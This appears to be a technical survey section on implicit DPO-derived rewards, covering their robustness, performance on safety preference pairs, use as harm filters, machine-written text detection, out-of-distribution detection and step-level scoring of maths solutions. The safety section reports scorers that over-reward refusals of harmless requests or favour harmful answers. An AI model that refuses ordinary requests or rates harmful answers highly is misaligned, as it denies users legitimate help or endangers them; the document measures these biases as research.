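The benchmark also rewords each prompt twice and checks whether the order of the four answers stays the same. The order holds in 59% and 56% of cases for the two DPO policies, about the same as the 58% for the leading explicit model. This stability is only weak evidence that the scores are good, since a score that hardly depends on the prompt will hardly change when the prompt is reworded. It also doesn't contradict the theory that implicit rewards are sensitive to wording, because that theory concerns the wording of the response, not the prompt.

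One reference-free score ranked 61.3% of pairs correctly, more than either DPO policy. It sums the log-probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the tokens of an answer, discounting later tokens so that the thirtieth counts about an eighth as much as the first. It may have done better because a reference model already makes a fitting answer more probable than an unfitting one, so dividing by its probability would remove some of the information that this benchmark tests. The models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

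*Reward Auditor*, from December 2025, measures how far a scorer's confidence (the implied probability that the better response is preferred) falls when text changes in ways that should not matter. Five of the changes, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, affect the prompt, and five affect the responses. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To check whether a fall could be due to chance, the method repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly selected falls and counts how often this produces a result as large as the real one.

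Only two of the 26 models tested are DPO policies, and they behave very differently. The table gives their effect sizes on chat pairs from RM-Bench, where a positive number means a loss of confidence.

| Change to the responses | Tulu 2 DPO 13B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Markdown structure | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Synonyms | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Translation | −0.08 | 0.46 |
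| Translation with Markdown structure | 0.01 | 0.70 |

All five of SOLAR's drops are statistically significant, but none of the Tulu policy's are. SOLAR's drops for length and Markdown are the largest of any model on the chat pairs, which fits its preference for short, plain answers on RM-Bench. Neither policy lost significant confidence when the prompt changed.

Explicit reward models also depend on wording. Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 17 of the 21 tested. The two DPO policies had opposite results, which is too little evidence to tell whether implicit rewards are generally more fragile. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily change which response scores higher.

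*Reward Auditor* ran the same models on safety pairs from RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to RewardBench, so implicit rewards have had at least some testing on the newer benchmark's data. Confidence fell more often and further on these pairs than on RM-Bench's safety pairs.

### Three patterns on safety pairs

RewardBench's safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, a model should refuse the request, and the refusal is the better response. In the other 250, the request is harmless but contains alarming words, and the helpful answer is better. The table gives accuracies for three DPO policies and two explicit reward models, with the number of pairs in brackets.

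| Model | Type | Dangerous (100) | Offensive (100) | XSTest, should refuse (154) | Do-Not-Answer (136) | XSTest, should respond (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | DPO | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | DPO | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 |
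| UltraRM-13B | Explicit | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 37.5 | 94.8 |

Tulu 2 DPO 70B is fairly balanced between refusing and complying. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores refusals so highly that it ranks the responses correctly for only 41.6% of the harmless requests. Zephyr-7B-Gemma has the opposite bias and scores the harmful answer above the refusal for three-quarters of the dangerous requests.

A rule that always picked the refusal would be right on 490 of the 740 pairs, or 66%. If every pair counts equally, Tulu gets about 84%, Qwen 71% and Zephyr-7B-Gemma 58%. Qwen is only slightly better than that rule, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is worse.

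UltraRM-13B, an explicit reward model, has much the same bias as Zephyr-7B-Gemma, so the log-ratio is not the cause. Lambert and colleagues attribute the bias to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. They suggest using these pairs as a quick check on a new model, especially one trained with DPO, which needs no further reinforcement learning before release. This is a reasonable first check, but a policy whose log-ratio is higher for refusals may still write harmful answers.

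### Recognising harm in a single text

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) defines a guardrail model, or safety filter, as a function that takes one text, either a user's message or a model's response, and labels it as harmful or not.

A scorer that gives 1 to every refusal and 0 to everything else would correctly rank all 490 pairs in which the refusal is better. It would be useless as a filter, because a cake recipe and instructions for poisoning someone would both get 0. Its AUROC for separating harmful answers from harmless ones would be 0.5. A log-ratio could easily behave similarly, since training on refusals raises the probability of a few stock phrases.

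A scorer that always prefers refusals does badly on the 250 harmless requests, but one that prefers refusals only when the request is dangerous could rank all 740 pairs correctly without checking whether an answer contains anything harmful. A filter built on it would block a sensible warning in reply to a dangerous request and let through a harmful answer to an innocent question. A model can therefore score well on safety pairs and still be a poor filter. In addition, no single log-ratio threshold suits every prompt.

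RewardBench, RM-Bench, *RMGAP* and *Reward Auditor* do not run the log-ratio and a dedicated safety classifier on the same single texts, which would be the direct test. *RMGAP* has a safety domain, but it contains only harmless requests, with all refusals removed, so the Tulu policy's score of 55.0% there does not show how well the policy detects harm.

Developers of safety classifiers use DPO to train the classifiers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) first trains a classifier on labelled examples, then improves it with DPO, using the first version as the reference model. The log-ratio is used only during training, and the finished classifier outputs a verdict. The paper evaluates the classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that it flags).

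Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how rare harmful texts are. In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 texts are unsafe, the filter has 90% recall but only about 15% precision, so its F1 is about 0.26. A useful test of the log-ratio would include harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals to many different prompts, and report both AUROC and F1 at a threshold chosen in advance.

### Helpfulness and harm in one number

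A filter needs a score for harm, but a preference-tuned policy usually learns from labels for overall quality or helpfulness. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) generated five responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with one model for helpfulness and another for harm. Of the methods compared, ordinary DPO produced responses that scored highest for both helpfulness and harm. The paper did not test the log-ratio in this experiment, but a policy that has learned to write such responses will probably also tend to score them highly.

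Adding safety labels to the training does not fully separate the two qualities. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from a reward of r − C·s, where r is helpfulness, s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and C is the size of the penalty. They derive the ratio of the probabilities that the optimal policy gives two responses. The resulting margin is the usual log-odds of the preference, minus a safety penalty:

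margin = log( p / (1 − p) ) − C · (s₁ − s₂)

Here p is the share of people who find the first response more helpful. Suppose the first response is unsafe, the second is safe, and 90% of people find the unsafe one more helpful. The first term is then 2.20. The margin is +1.20 with C = 1, so the unsafe response still wins, and −2.80 with C = 5, so the safe one wins. But two safe responses could also produce a margin of −2.80 if only 6% of people found the first one more helpful, so we can't tell from the margin alone whether a response lost because it was harmful or because it was unhelpful.

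The same formula points to a cleaner score. Suppose a developer trains a second policy from the same reference model, using only the helpfulness labels. Dividing the safe policy's probability by this policy's probability cancels both the helpfulness reward and the reference model:

β log( π_safe(y|x) / π_help(y|x) ) = −C · s − β log( 1 − q + q · exp(−C/β) )

where q is the probability that the helpfulness-only policy gives an unsafe response to the prompt. The second term, including its minus sign, always lies between 0 and C. Safe responses therefore never score below zero and unsafe ones never score above it, whatever the prompt. With β = 0.1, C = 1 and q = 0.3, a safe response scores about +0.04 and an unsafe one −0.96. With q = 0.99, the scores are +0.46 and −0.54.

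In theory, a threshold of zero would work for every prompt. This is possible because the safety labels apply to single responses, so they contain information that preferences between two responses lack. The result assumes that both policies are optimal and that responses divide clearly into safe and unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such a score.

Nguyen and colleagues also departed from the formula in practice because they found that a large C made training unstable. They reversed the labels of pairs in which the more helpful response was unsafe and the other was safe, dropped pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and used a moderate C for the rest. The policy gets no training signal from the dropped pairs, although a filter would have to handle similar responses.

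Their experiments used two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, and about 27,000 training pairs. The method improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier approaches to safety training. They measured harm with a separately trained 7-billion-parameter cost model rather than the policy's own log-ratio. The results therefore show that the training makes a policy's answers safer, but they do not show how well that policy would recognise unsafe answers written by someone else.

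### Recovering a reward from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning is another way, besides the log-ratio, to extract a reward from a tuned model. It starts with examples of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied it to two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, after using RLHF to make their output less toxic.

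They treated text from the tuned model as good examples and text from the model before tuning as bad ones. They then trained a linear layer on the frozen base model to score the good examples higher, with a larger penalty when a toxic text scored higher instead. The log-ratio also compares the model before and after tuning, but it computes the reward directly from the two models' probabilities. The recovered reward is computed from the network's internal representation of the text, as in an explicit reward model.

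The test set had 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences. The recovered reward classified 84.2% correctly with the smaller model and 88.5% with the larger one, slightly better than the reward model used for the original tuning. The test uses single texts, so it is closer to a filter's task than any of the pair benchmarks. But half of the sentences were toxic, a much larger share than most filters would receive, and toxic language is easier to spot than a polite answer with dangerous content.

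The result may also depend more on the base model than on the tuning. If Pythia already represents toxic and non-toxic text differently, a linear layer could learn to separate them from almost any set of labelled examples. However, when the original tuning had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right only 50% of the time. The quality of the tuned model's output clearly affects the result, but the experiment doesn't show how closely the recovered reward matches the original one.

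Joselowitz and colleagues also found that very different rewards could explain the same behaviour. They saved a reward model after each of 60 passes over the data. Eight of these models had F1 scores above 0.80, but the sizes of the scores they gave to toxic and non-toxic sentences varied widely from model to model. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded clean text. Two given models and a value of β fully determine the log-ratio, so it does not have this ambiguity. With a recovered reward, the operator would have to set a new threshold after every training run.

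## Detecting machine-written text and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have done little testing of the log-ratio as a safety filter for single texts, but more as a detector of machine-written text, which is also a single-text task. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a detector called IRM. It is zero-shot, meaning that it needs no training on examples of human and machine writing, although choosing its threshold still requires some labelled text.

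### How the IRM detector works

IRM needs two public models from the same family. A chat model acts as the policy, and the base model it grew out of acts as the reference model. The operator computes the text's log-ratio without a prompt and leaves out β, which doesn't affect the ranking:

r(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

A text that scores above the threshold counts as machine-written.

With an empty prompt, the offset from Z(x) is the same for every text, so a single threshold can account for it. But developers train chat models to answer prompts, so this training only indirectly affects the probabilities the models assign without a prompt.

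### Results on DetectRL

The main test used the *DetectRL* benchmark (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which was built from academic abstracts, news articles, short stories and Yelp reviews. The human texts all predate ChatGPT. The machine texts come from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B. Wu and colleagues made detection harder by asking the models to imitate human style, paraphrasing their output, adding misspellings and mixing in human sentences.

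Detection papers usually multiply AUROC and F1 by 100, so an AUROC of 50 is chance level. The overall DetectRL score averages four AUROCs and nine F1 scores, so it is not the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly. IRM's score depends heavily on which pair of models it uses.

| Model pair | IRM's overall score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.08 |
| Gemma-2B | 83.72 |
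| Qwen2-0.5B | 82.79 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 82.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.57 |

Binoculars, the strongest earlier zero-shot method in the comparison, also uses two models. It divides a text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens are under one model, by a cross-perplexity that compares the two models' predictions (*DivScore*, 2025). Binoculars scores 87.67 with the Llama-3.2-1B pair, four points below IRM, and 77.81 with Gemma-2-2B, slightly above IRM. ReMoDetect, a detector trained from a reward model, scores 85.86.

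Liu and colleagues conclude that IRM outperforms existing supervised methods, but they left out the trained classifiers on DetectRL's own leaderboard. The best of these, a version of the small language model RoBERTa, scores 93.02, and the other three score between 90.59 and 91.71. IRM's best result falls just short of the top classifier, which is impressive for a method that needs no training. IRM also does better when the threshold is set, or the classifier trained, on one domain and tested on another, with an average F1 of 90.23 compared with 83.00 for the top classifier.

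The Gemma-2-2B pair does well on academic abstracts and news, with an AUROC of about 97, but poorly on stories (76.47) and reviews (68.42). The Llama-3.2-1B pair stays above 97 on all four. Neither size nor release date predicts how well a pair will do, so an operator could easily pick a poor one without noticing.

IRM does worse on human text that a model has polished, which DetectRL labels as human. With the Llama-3.2-1B pair, IRM's AUROC falls to 85.36. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 23% of the polished human texts, given equal numbers of human and machine texts. Liu and colleagues suggest that polishing raises the text's reward by making it more fluent. But the polishing model also chose some of the words, so the score may reflect machine-written wording in a text whose ideas are human. Whether flagging such a text is an error depends on whether the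 operator wants to detect machine editing.

### Why the threshold moves with length

IRM's score is a sum over tokens, so it grows in magnitude as a text gets longer. If machine text averages −0.05 per token and human text −0.15, the typical totals at 100 tokens are −5 and −15, and a threshold of −10 separates them. At 400 tokens the totals are −20 and −60. A threshold of −10 would label both texts as human, and the best threshold would be −40.

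Measured thresholds roughly follow this pattern. Liu and colleagues found the best threshold for each 20-word band up to 360 words, and it changed roughly linearly with length. In DetectRL's length tests, the threshold comes from one length band and the test texts from another. The Llama-3.2-1B pair's F1 is 82 to 83 in these tests, compared with about 92 to 94 in the main tests. With Gemma-2-2B, whose best threshold varies erratically for texts of 160 to 220 words, F1 drops to about 60.

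An obvious remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens, as Liu and colleagues do on a later benchmark where lengths vary widely. In the example, the best threshold then becomes −0.10 at any length. The average is no longer the implicit reward from the DPO derivation, which is a sum, but detection doesn't require it to be.

Short texts give a detector less evidence, and averaging can't make up for that. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a method closely related to IRM that uses the average. Across three Llama pairs, its AUROC was 75.8 on texts of up to 40 words, 93.1 at 81 to 120 words and 98.9 at 321 to 360.

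### A second set of tests

The same work separately tests IRM with seven model pairs on DetectRL and two other benchmarks, RealDet and RAID. Bao and colleagues also propose a variant, EchoPrompt. Besides averaging, it only adds an introduction to the chat model's input, presenting the text as something an AI assistant wrote at a user's request. The base model still gets the text alone. The table shows average AUROC.

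| Model pair | IRM | EchoPrompt | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.87 | 95.56 | 90.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.56 | 93.35 | 90.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.69 | 93.14 | 89.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.65 | 92.03 | 85.87 |
| Falcon-7B | 81.98 | 86.91 | 85.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.40 | 76.78 | 69.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.91 | 71.74 | 70.12 |

These results confirm that IRM works well with some Llama pairs and poorly with Qwen2.5. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related and the same size, but their results differ by nine points. EchoPrompt improves on IRM with six of the seven pairs, so the empty prompt is usually not the best choice, although it simplifies the algebra.

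A detector with a high AUROC can also have a modest detection rate at the strict thresholds that schools or publishers would need. With the Llama-3-8B pair and a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, IRM catches 73.11% of machine texts on average and 51.20% on RealDet. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, a detector with the average rate would catch about 73 of them, miss 27 and wrongly flag 9 human-written essays.

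### Reward or likelihood ratio

In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) introduced the idea that reward reveals machine writing. They argue that because developers train chat models to produce text that people prefer, a reward model should score this text even above human writing. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy well aligned with human preferences should yield a good reward, and hence a good detector.

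The first evidence came from a 500-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8 without further training. Averaged over stories, news and biomedical text, however, its AUROC was 79.0, and it detected only 16.7% of GPT-4's texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further on questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, with ChatGPT's answer marked as preferred. They added human texts that Llama 3 had partly rewritten, ranking these between the human and ChatGPT answers, and limited how much the model's scores could change on the original preference data. AUROC rose to 97.9 and the detection rate to 77.0%. But this training directly rewarded machine authorship, so ReMoDetect's success as a detector is weak evidence of what people prefer.

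Ordinary reward models do much worse on DetectRL. Two that Liu and colleagues tested, GRM-gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, have average AUROCs of 51.07 and 45.47 across the four domains, which is about chance and slightly below it. GRM-gemma2-2B tends to score machine-written stories above human ones (AUROC 70.16) but machine-written reviews below human ones (37.33). The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, among the best on RewardBench, do better but reach only 63 to 71. The results don't show that a better reward model makes a better detector, which we would expect if IRM worked by measuring reward.

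This evidence has a gap, because explicit reward models learn to score responses to prompts and may be at a disadvantage when they judge a text without its prompt. IRM also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve reward. Suppose that one probability distribution describes machine text and another describes human text. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no test catches more machine text at the same false-positive rate than dividing a text's probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second and applying a threshold. A chat model roughly approximates the first distribution, and a base model, trained mostly on text that people wrote, roughly approximates the second. IRM's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the text.

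Several results fit this explanation well:

- Lee and colleagues' detector also recognises text from OLMo-7B-SFT, which learned from example answers and had no preference tuning, with AUROCs of 94.1 to 99.2. They suggest that the example answers teach preferences indirectly. A shared assistant style would explain the result just as well.
- Bao and colleagues measured the effect of an assistant-style introduction on base models alone. With Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the average log-probability per token by 0.039 for machine text and lowered it by 0.038 for human text. Part of the signal is therefore available from a model that has had no preference tuning.
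- The Llama-3.2-1B pair does best on text from Llama 2 70B, with an AUROC of 99.35. A likelihood ratio should work best when the model in the numerator resembles the one that wrote the text.

On RAID, IRM detects text from chat models much better than text from base models. Its AUROC is 99.35 for the chat version of Mistral and 62.25 for the base version, and for MPT the figures are 92.42 and 57.57. This result is less helpful for choosing between the explanations, because both predict it. Under the likelihood-ratio account, IRM should miss a base model's text because it should resemble the output of the model in the denominator more than that of the model in the numerator. Under the reward account, IRM should miss it because base models weren't tuned to earn reward.

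The two accounts don't conflict mathematically, since every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio. Here the log-ratio mostly seems to measure resemblance to assistant writing. A quality score computed from a chat model and its base model will therefore tend to favour machine-written answers over human ones, even when the human answer is better.

### Do rewards add up over training stages?

A released chat model has usually gone through several rounds of training, while the developer publishes only the first and last models. Liu and colleagues argue that the missing models don't matter. If each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, its reward is β times the log-ratio of the new model to the old one, plus a constant. For two rounds, from π₀ to π₁ to π₂, the sum is

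β log(π₁ / π₀) + β log(π₂ / π₁) = β log(π₂ / π₀)

The middle model cancels, and the same happens with any number of rounds.

The cancellation requires the same β in every round. Suppose the first round uses β = 0.1 and raises a text's log-probability by 10, while the second uses β = 0.5 and lowers it by 4. The rewards are 1.0 and −2.0, for a total of −1.0, but the log-ratio of the last model to the first is +6. A text that neither round affected scores zero on both measures, so this text ranks below it by total reward and above it by IRM. Computing the correct total requires the middle model and both values of β.

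The argument also treats every round as an optimisation of reward with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning first, in which developers raise the probability of example answers. That stage has no β and no preference pairs. One can still compute its log-ratio and call it a reward, but it measures similarity to the example answers. The sum mixes this similarity with what the model learned from preferences in later rounds.

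For detection the mixture is probably an advantage, because supervised fine-tuning is where a base model first learns to write like an assistant.

### Newer generators

All four models behind DetectRL's machine text date from 2023, but IRM also works on text from at least one later generation of models. Liu and colleagues tested it on the benchmark from *DivScore*, which covers specialised subjects and uses generators from 2024 and early 2025. With the Llama-3.2-1B pair, AUROC was 97.39 for DeepSeek-R1, 99.27 for DeepSeek-V3, 99.08 for GPT-4o and 97.95 for o3-mini. The average of 98.42 is nearly the same as ReMoDetect's 98.47 and slightly above Binoculars' 97.09.

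*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, late 2026) gives less reason for confidence, though its main comparison of zero-shot methods on three newer benchmarks leaves out IRM. Binoculars averaged 68.63, with 91.09 on one benchmark and 46.38 on another. Plain log-likelihood had an AUROC of 2.84 on text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, so it ranked nearly all the machine text as more human than the human text. It scored 78.34 on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, so a statistic that works on one model can evidently rank text backwards on a closely related one.

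Their own method averaged 94.80 with a single base model. It measures how much each token's probability rises when the model is given all the preceding text instead of only the previous token, then subtracts the rise expected from the model's own predictions. Tang and colleagues also describe Alignment Imprint, a direct successor to IRM, which gives more weight to surprising tokens and standardises the log-ratio using the base model's predictions.

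Text from current frontier models is even harder for some trained detectors to identify. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical proofs and scientific prose from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram 4, a trained detector, labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI-written or mixed. *SnapJudge*'s own detectors also caught clearly less text from these two models than from older ones.

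One alternative is to ask a strong model directly whether a text is machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed models now match trained detectors and rarely label human writing as machine-written, though false positives rise on newer text. On a sample of 860 documents, current frontier models correctly identified the source of both the prose and the ideas 91% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o.

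It is unclear how well IRM detects text from such models. If IRM is a likelihood ratio, it should become less effective as their style diverges from that of the small chat model in the numerator. A newer pair of models might not help, given the poor result with Qwen3-8B.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The same pair of probabilities can also be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, explicitly starting from likelihood ratios. An out-of-distribution input differs substantially from a model's training data, as a cooking question would for a legal assistant. A system that recognises such inputs can refuse them or pass them to a general model.

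In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) score a text by dividing its probability under the base model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on the familiar data. This is the inverse of IRM's ratio, so a high score means the text is unfamiliar. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ideal numerator would be the text's probability under the distribution of unfamiliar texts. That distribution is unknown, so they use the base model in its place, as a broad model of human language.

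The table compares this ratio with likelihood alone, using Llama 2 7B. The figures are AUROCs, and the fine-tuning used only familiar text.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| Voice commands (SNIPS) | Two other kinds of command | 91.2 | 99.3 |
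| Assistant queries (CLINC150) | Queries outside its scope | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The 0.8 in the first row is due to length. The film-review sentences are much shorter than the newsgroup posts, so their total probability is higher and they look more familiar. Dividing by a second model's probability removes most of this effect.

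The ratio does worse than likelihood alone on text-message spam. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers deliberately misspell words, so their messages don't resemble the ordinary language the base model represents. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model on spam and used it in the numerator, AUROC rose from 86.6 to 100.0. Neither model was trained on preferences, so a ratio of two language models can classify text without measuring anyone's approval.

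Simpler methods are competitive on some of these tasks. An earlier method that measures distances between a RoBERTa model's internal representations scored between 99 and 100 at telling newsgroup posts from film reviews. On CLINC150, a method that also uses the category labels of the familiar queries scored 98.2, compared with 91.7 for the ratio. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found that a detector using cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two representations, beat the others they tried. Zhang and colleagues did not include this detector in their tests on closely related inputs.

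An older study using GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than a method based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to pull similar texts together and push different ones apart. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using Llama 2, and the ratio did better on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

Short questions are difficult because they contain little text. With MetaMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4 when the unfamiliar questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer the questions, since it tends to reply to unfamiliar ones with irrelevant calculations or repetition. They then also computed the ratio for the answer, either on its own or conditional on the question.

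On the mathematics model, the conditional ratio did best against SQuAD, scoring 73.9, compared with 63.8 for the ratio for the answer alone. On a legal model, the conditional ratio scored 39.2 and the ratio for the answer alone scored 90.8. When the unfamiliar inputs were everyday physical questions, the legal model's conditional ratio fell to 0.45, which means it rated nearly every unfamiliar question as more familiar than the legal ones. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above chance throughout, so it is the safer default for an operator who has no unfamiliar questions to test with.

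## Finding the wrong step in a chain of reasoning

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a scorer can split it into parts and look for the part that lowered the total. In a solution to a maths problem, that part might contain the mistake.

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. A process reward model, or PRM, scores every step, usually a line or a paragraph. Developers can train an outcome model using only an answer key to check the final answers, but a PRM normally needs a label for each step.

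Human experts can label each step, as they did for the widely used PRM800K dataset, but this is slow and expensive. The usual automatic substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. A model finishes the solution several times, starting after a given step, and that step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight attempts per step requires 80 completions.

These labels are also noisy. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human labels and found errors in both directions. The labels may place the mistake too early if a weak model fails to reach the right answer from a correct step, or too late if a strong model repairs the mistake.

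### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores without any step labels. Developers train a model on final outcomes, with its reward written as the log-ratio. The running score after t steps is then the log-ratio of the partial solution:

q_t = β log( π(first t steps | x) / π_ref(first t steps | x) )

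The score of step t is the change it causes, q_t − q_(t−1), which equals β times the log-ratio of that step's own tokens. The main result gives the running score a meaning:

q_t = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

Here r(y) is the implicit reward of a complete solution, and E averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from step t.

The proof starts from exp(r(y)/β), which is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete solution. It equals the ratio for the first t steps multiplied by the ratio for the remaining steps. The second ratio averages to 1 over the reference model's continuations, just as Z(x) is 1 when the reward is the log-ratio, so only the ratio for the first t steps is left.

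So q_t estimates how well the partial solution would turn out if the reference model finished it. The average gives more weight to endings with higher rewards. Suppose two endings are equally likely, their final rewards are +0.20 and −0.20, and β is 0.05. The plain average is zero, but q_t is 0.17. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for given final rewards, q_t lies between the plain average and the maximum, moving towards the average as β grows and towards the maximum as β shrinks.

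The equation holds whenever both models write from left to right, the reference model gives every continuation some probability, and the reward is the log-ratio. The models can be trained with DPO, with another loss, or not at all, just as every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio. The equation means that q_t forecasts the scorer's own final score, which is useful only if that score tracks correct answers.

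Yuan and colleagues also argue that q_t should be more accurate than Monte Carlo labels, which estimate either the average or the maximum and err in opposite directions. But their bounds apply to the learned reward, whereas Monte Carlo labels come from checking real answers, so the bounds can't establish which is more accurate.

### A three-step example

The numbers in this example are invented. A school has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 6. How many pens are left? β is again 0.05.

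| Step | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Step score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 96 | −8.0 | −10.0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2. 96 − 6 = 80 | −15.0 | −9.0 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3. The answer is 80. | −4.0 | −5.0 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

Step 2 has by far the lowest score, and it contains the mistake. Step 3 gets a positive score even though its answer is wrong, because it follows from step 2 and adds no new mistake.

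An operator can use these scores to choose among several solutions or to find the first error in one. To choose, Yuan and colleagues score each solution by its lowest-scoring step, here −0.30, and pick the solution with the highest result. To find the first error, the operator sets a threshold, say −0.10, and reports the first step that scores below it. This threshold has to work across problems, whereas choosing among solutions only requires comparing scores within the same problem.

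### What the score of one token means

The same split works for single tokens. Several months before the work on step scores, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had argued that DPO learns a value function at this level. For an optimal policy they derive

β log( π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) ) = r(token) + V(prefix with token) − V(prefix)

where r(token) is any reward for the token itself, and V is the value of a prefix, meaning the future reward that the best policy can expect from there, after the penalty for departing from the reference model. If only the finished answer earns a reward, every earlier token's score is simply a change in value. Yuan and colleagues extended the idea from DPO to other training losses.

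A low score therefore doesn't mean that a token or step is false. A true but useless step can lower the chance of a correct final answer, and an error that the model would normally correct may hardly affect it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs, which score whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict eventual success and, by that definition, include the log-ratio.

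A more basic problem is that the training loss depends only on the total implicit reward of each complete response, so two policies that divide the same total differently among the tokens have the same loss. A single example therefore doesn't show which token made the response worse. The model has to learn this from many examples, and how well it does so is an empirical question.

The evidence in *From r to Q* is encouraging but thin. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The altered words stood out in the token scores, and the scores of the other words changed little. The researchers call such observations qualitative and ask for a larger study.

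Their analysis also complicates the choice of threshold. On text that the reference model writes, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Good steps in the reference model's usual style will therefore tend to score slightly below zero, and long steps will tend to score lower than short ones.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

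Yuan and colleagues tested their method on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For training, they took 33,000 other maths problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and checked the final answers. They trained the same model with four losses. DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) used pairs of one right and one wrong solution. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) and ordinary cross-entropy used single solutions labelled right or wrong.

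Each scorer picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three generators of different strength. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when picking from 64 solutions, and the average over all nine tests. With a single attempt, the three generators solve 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the problems.

| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
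| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
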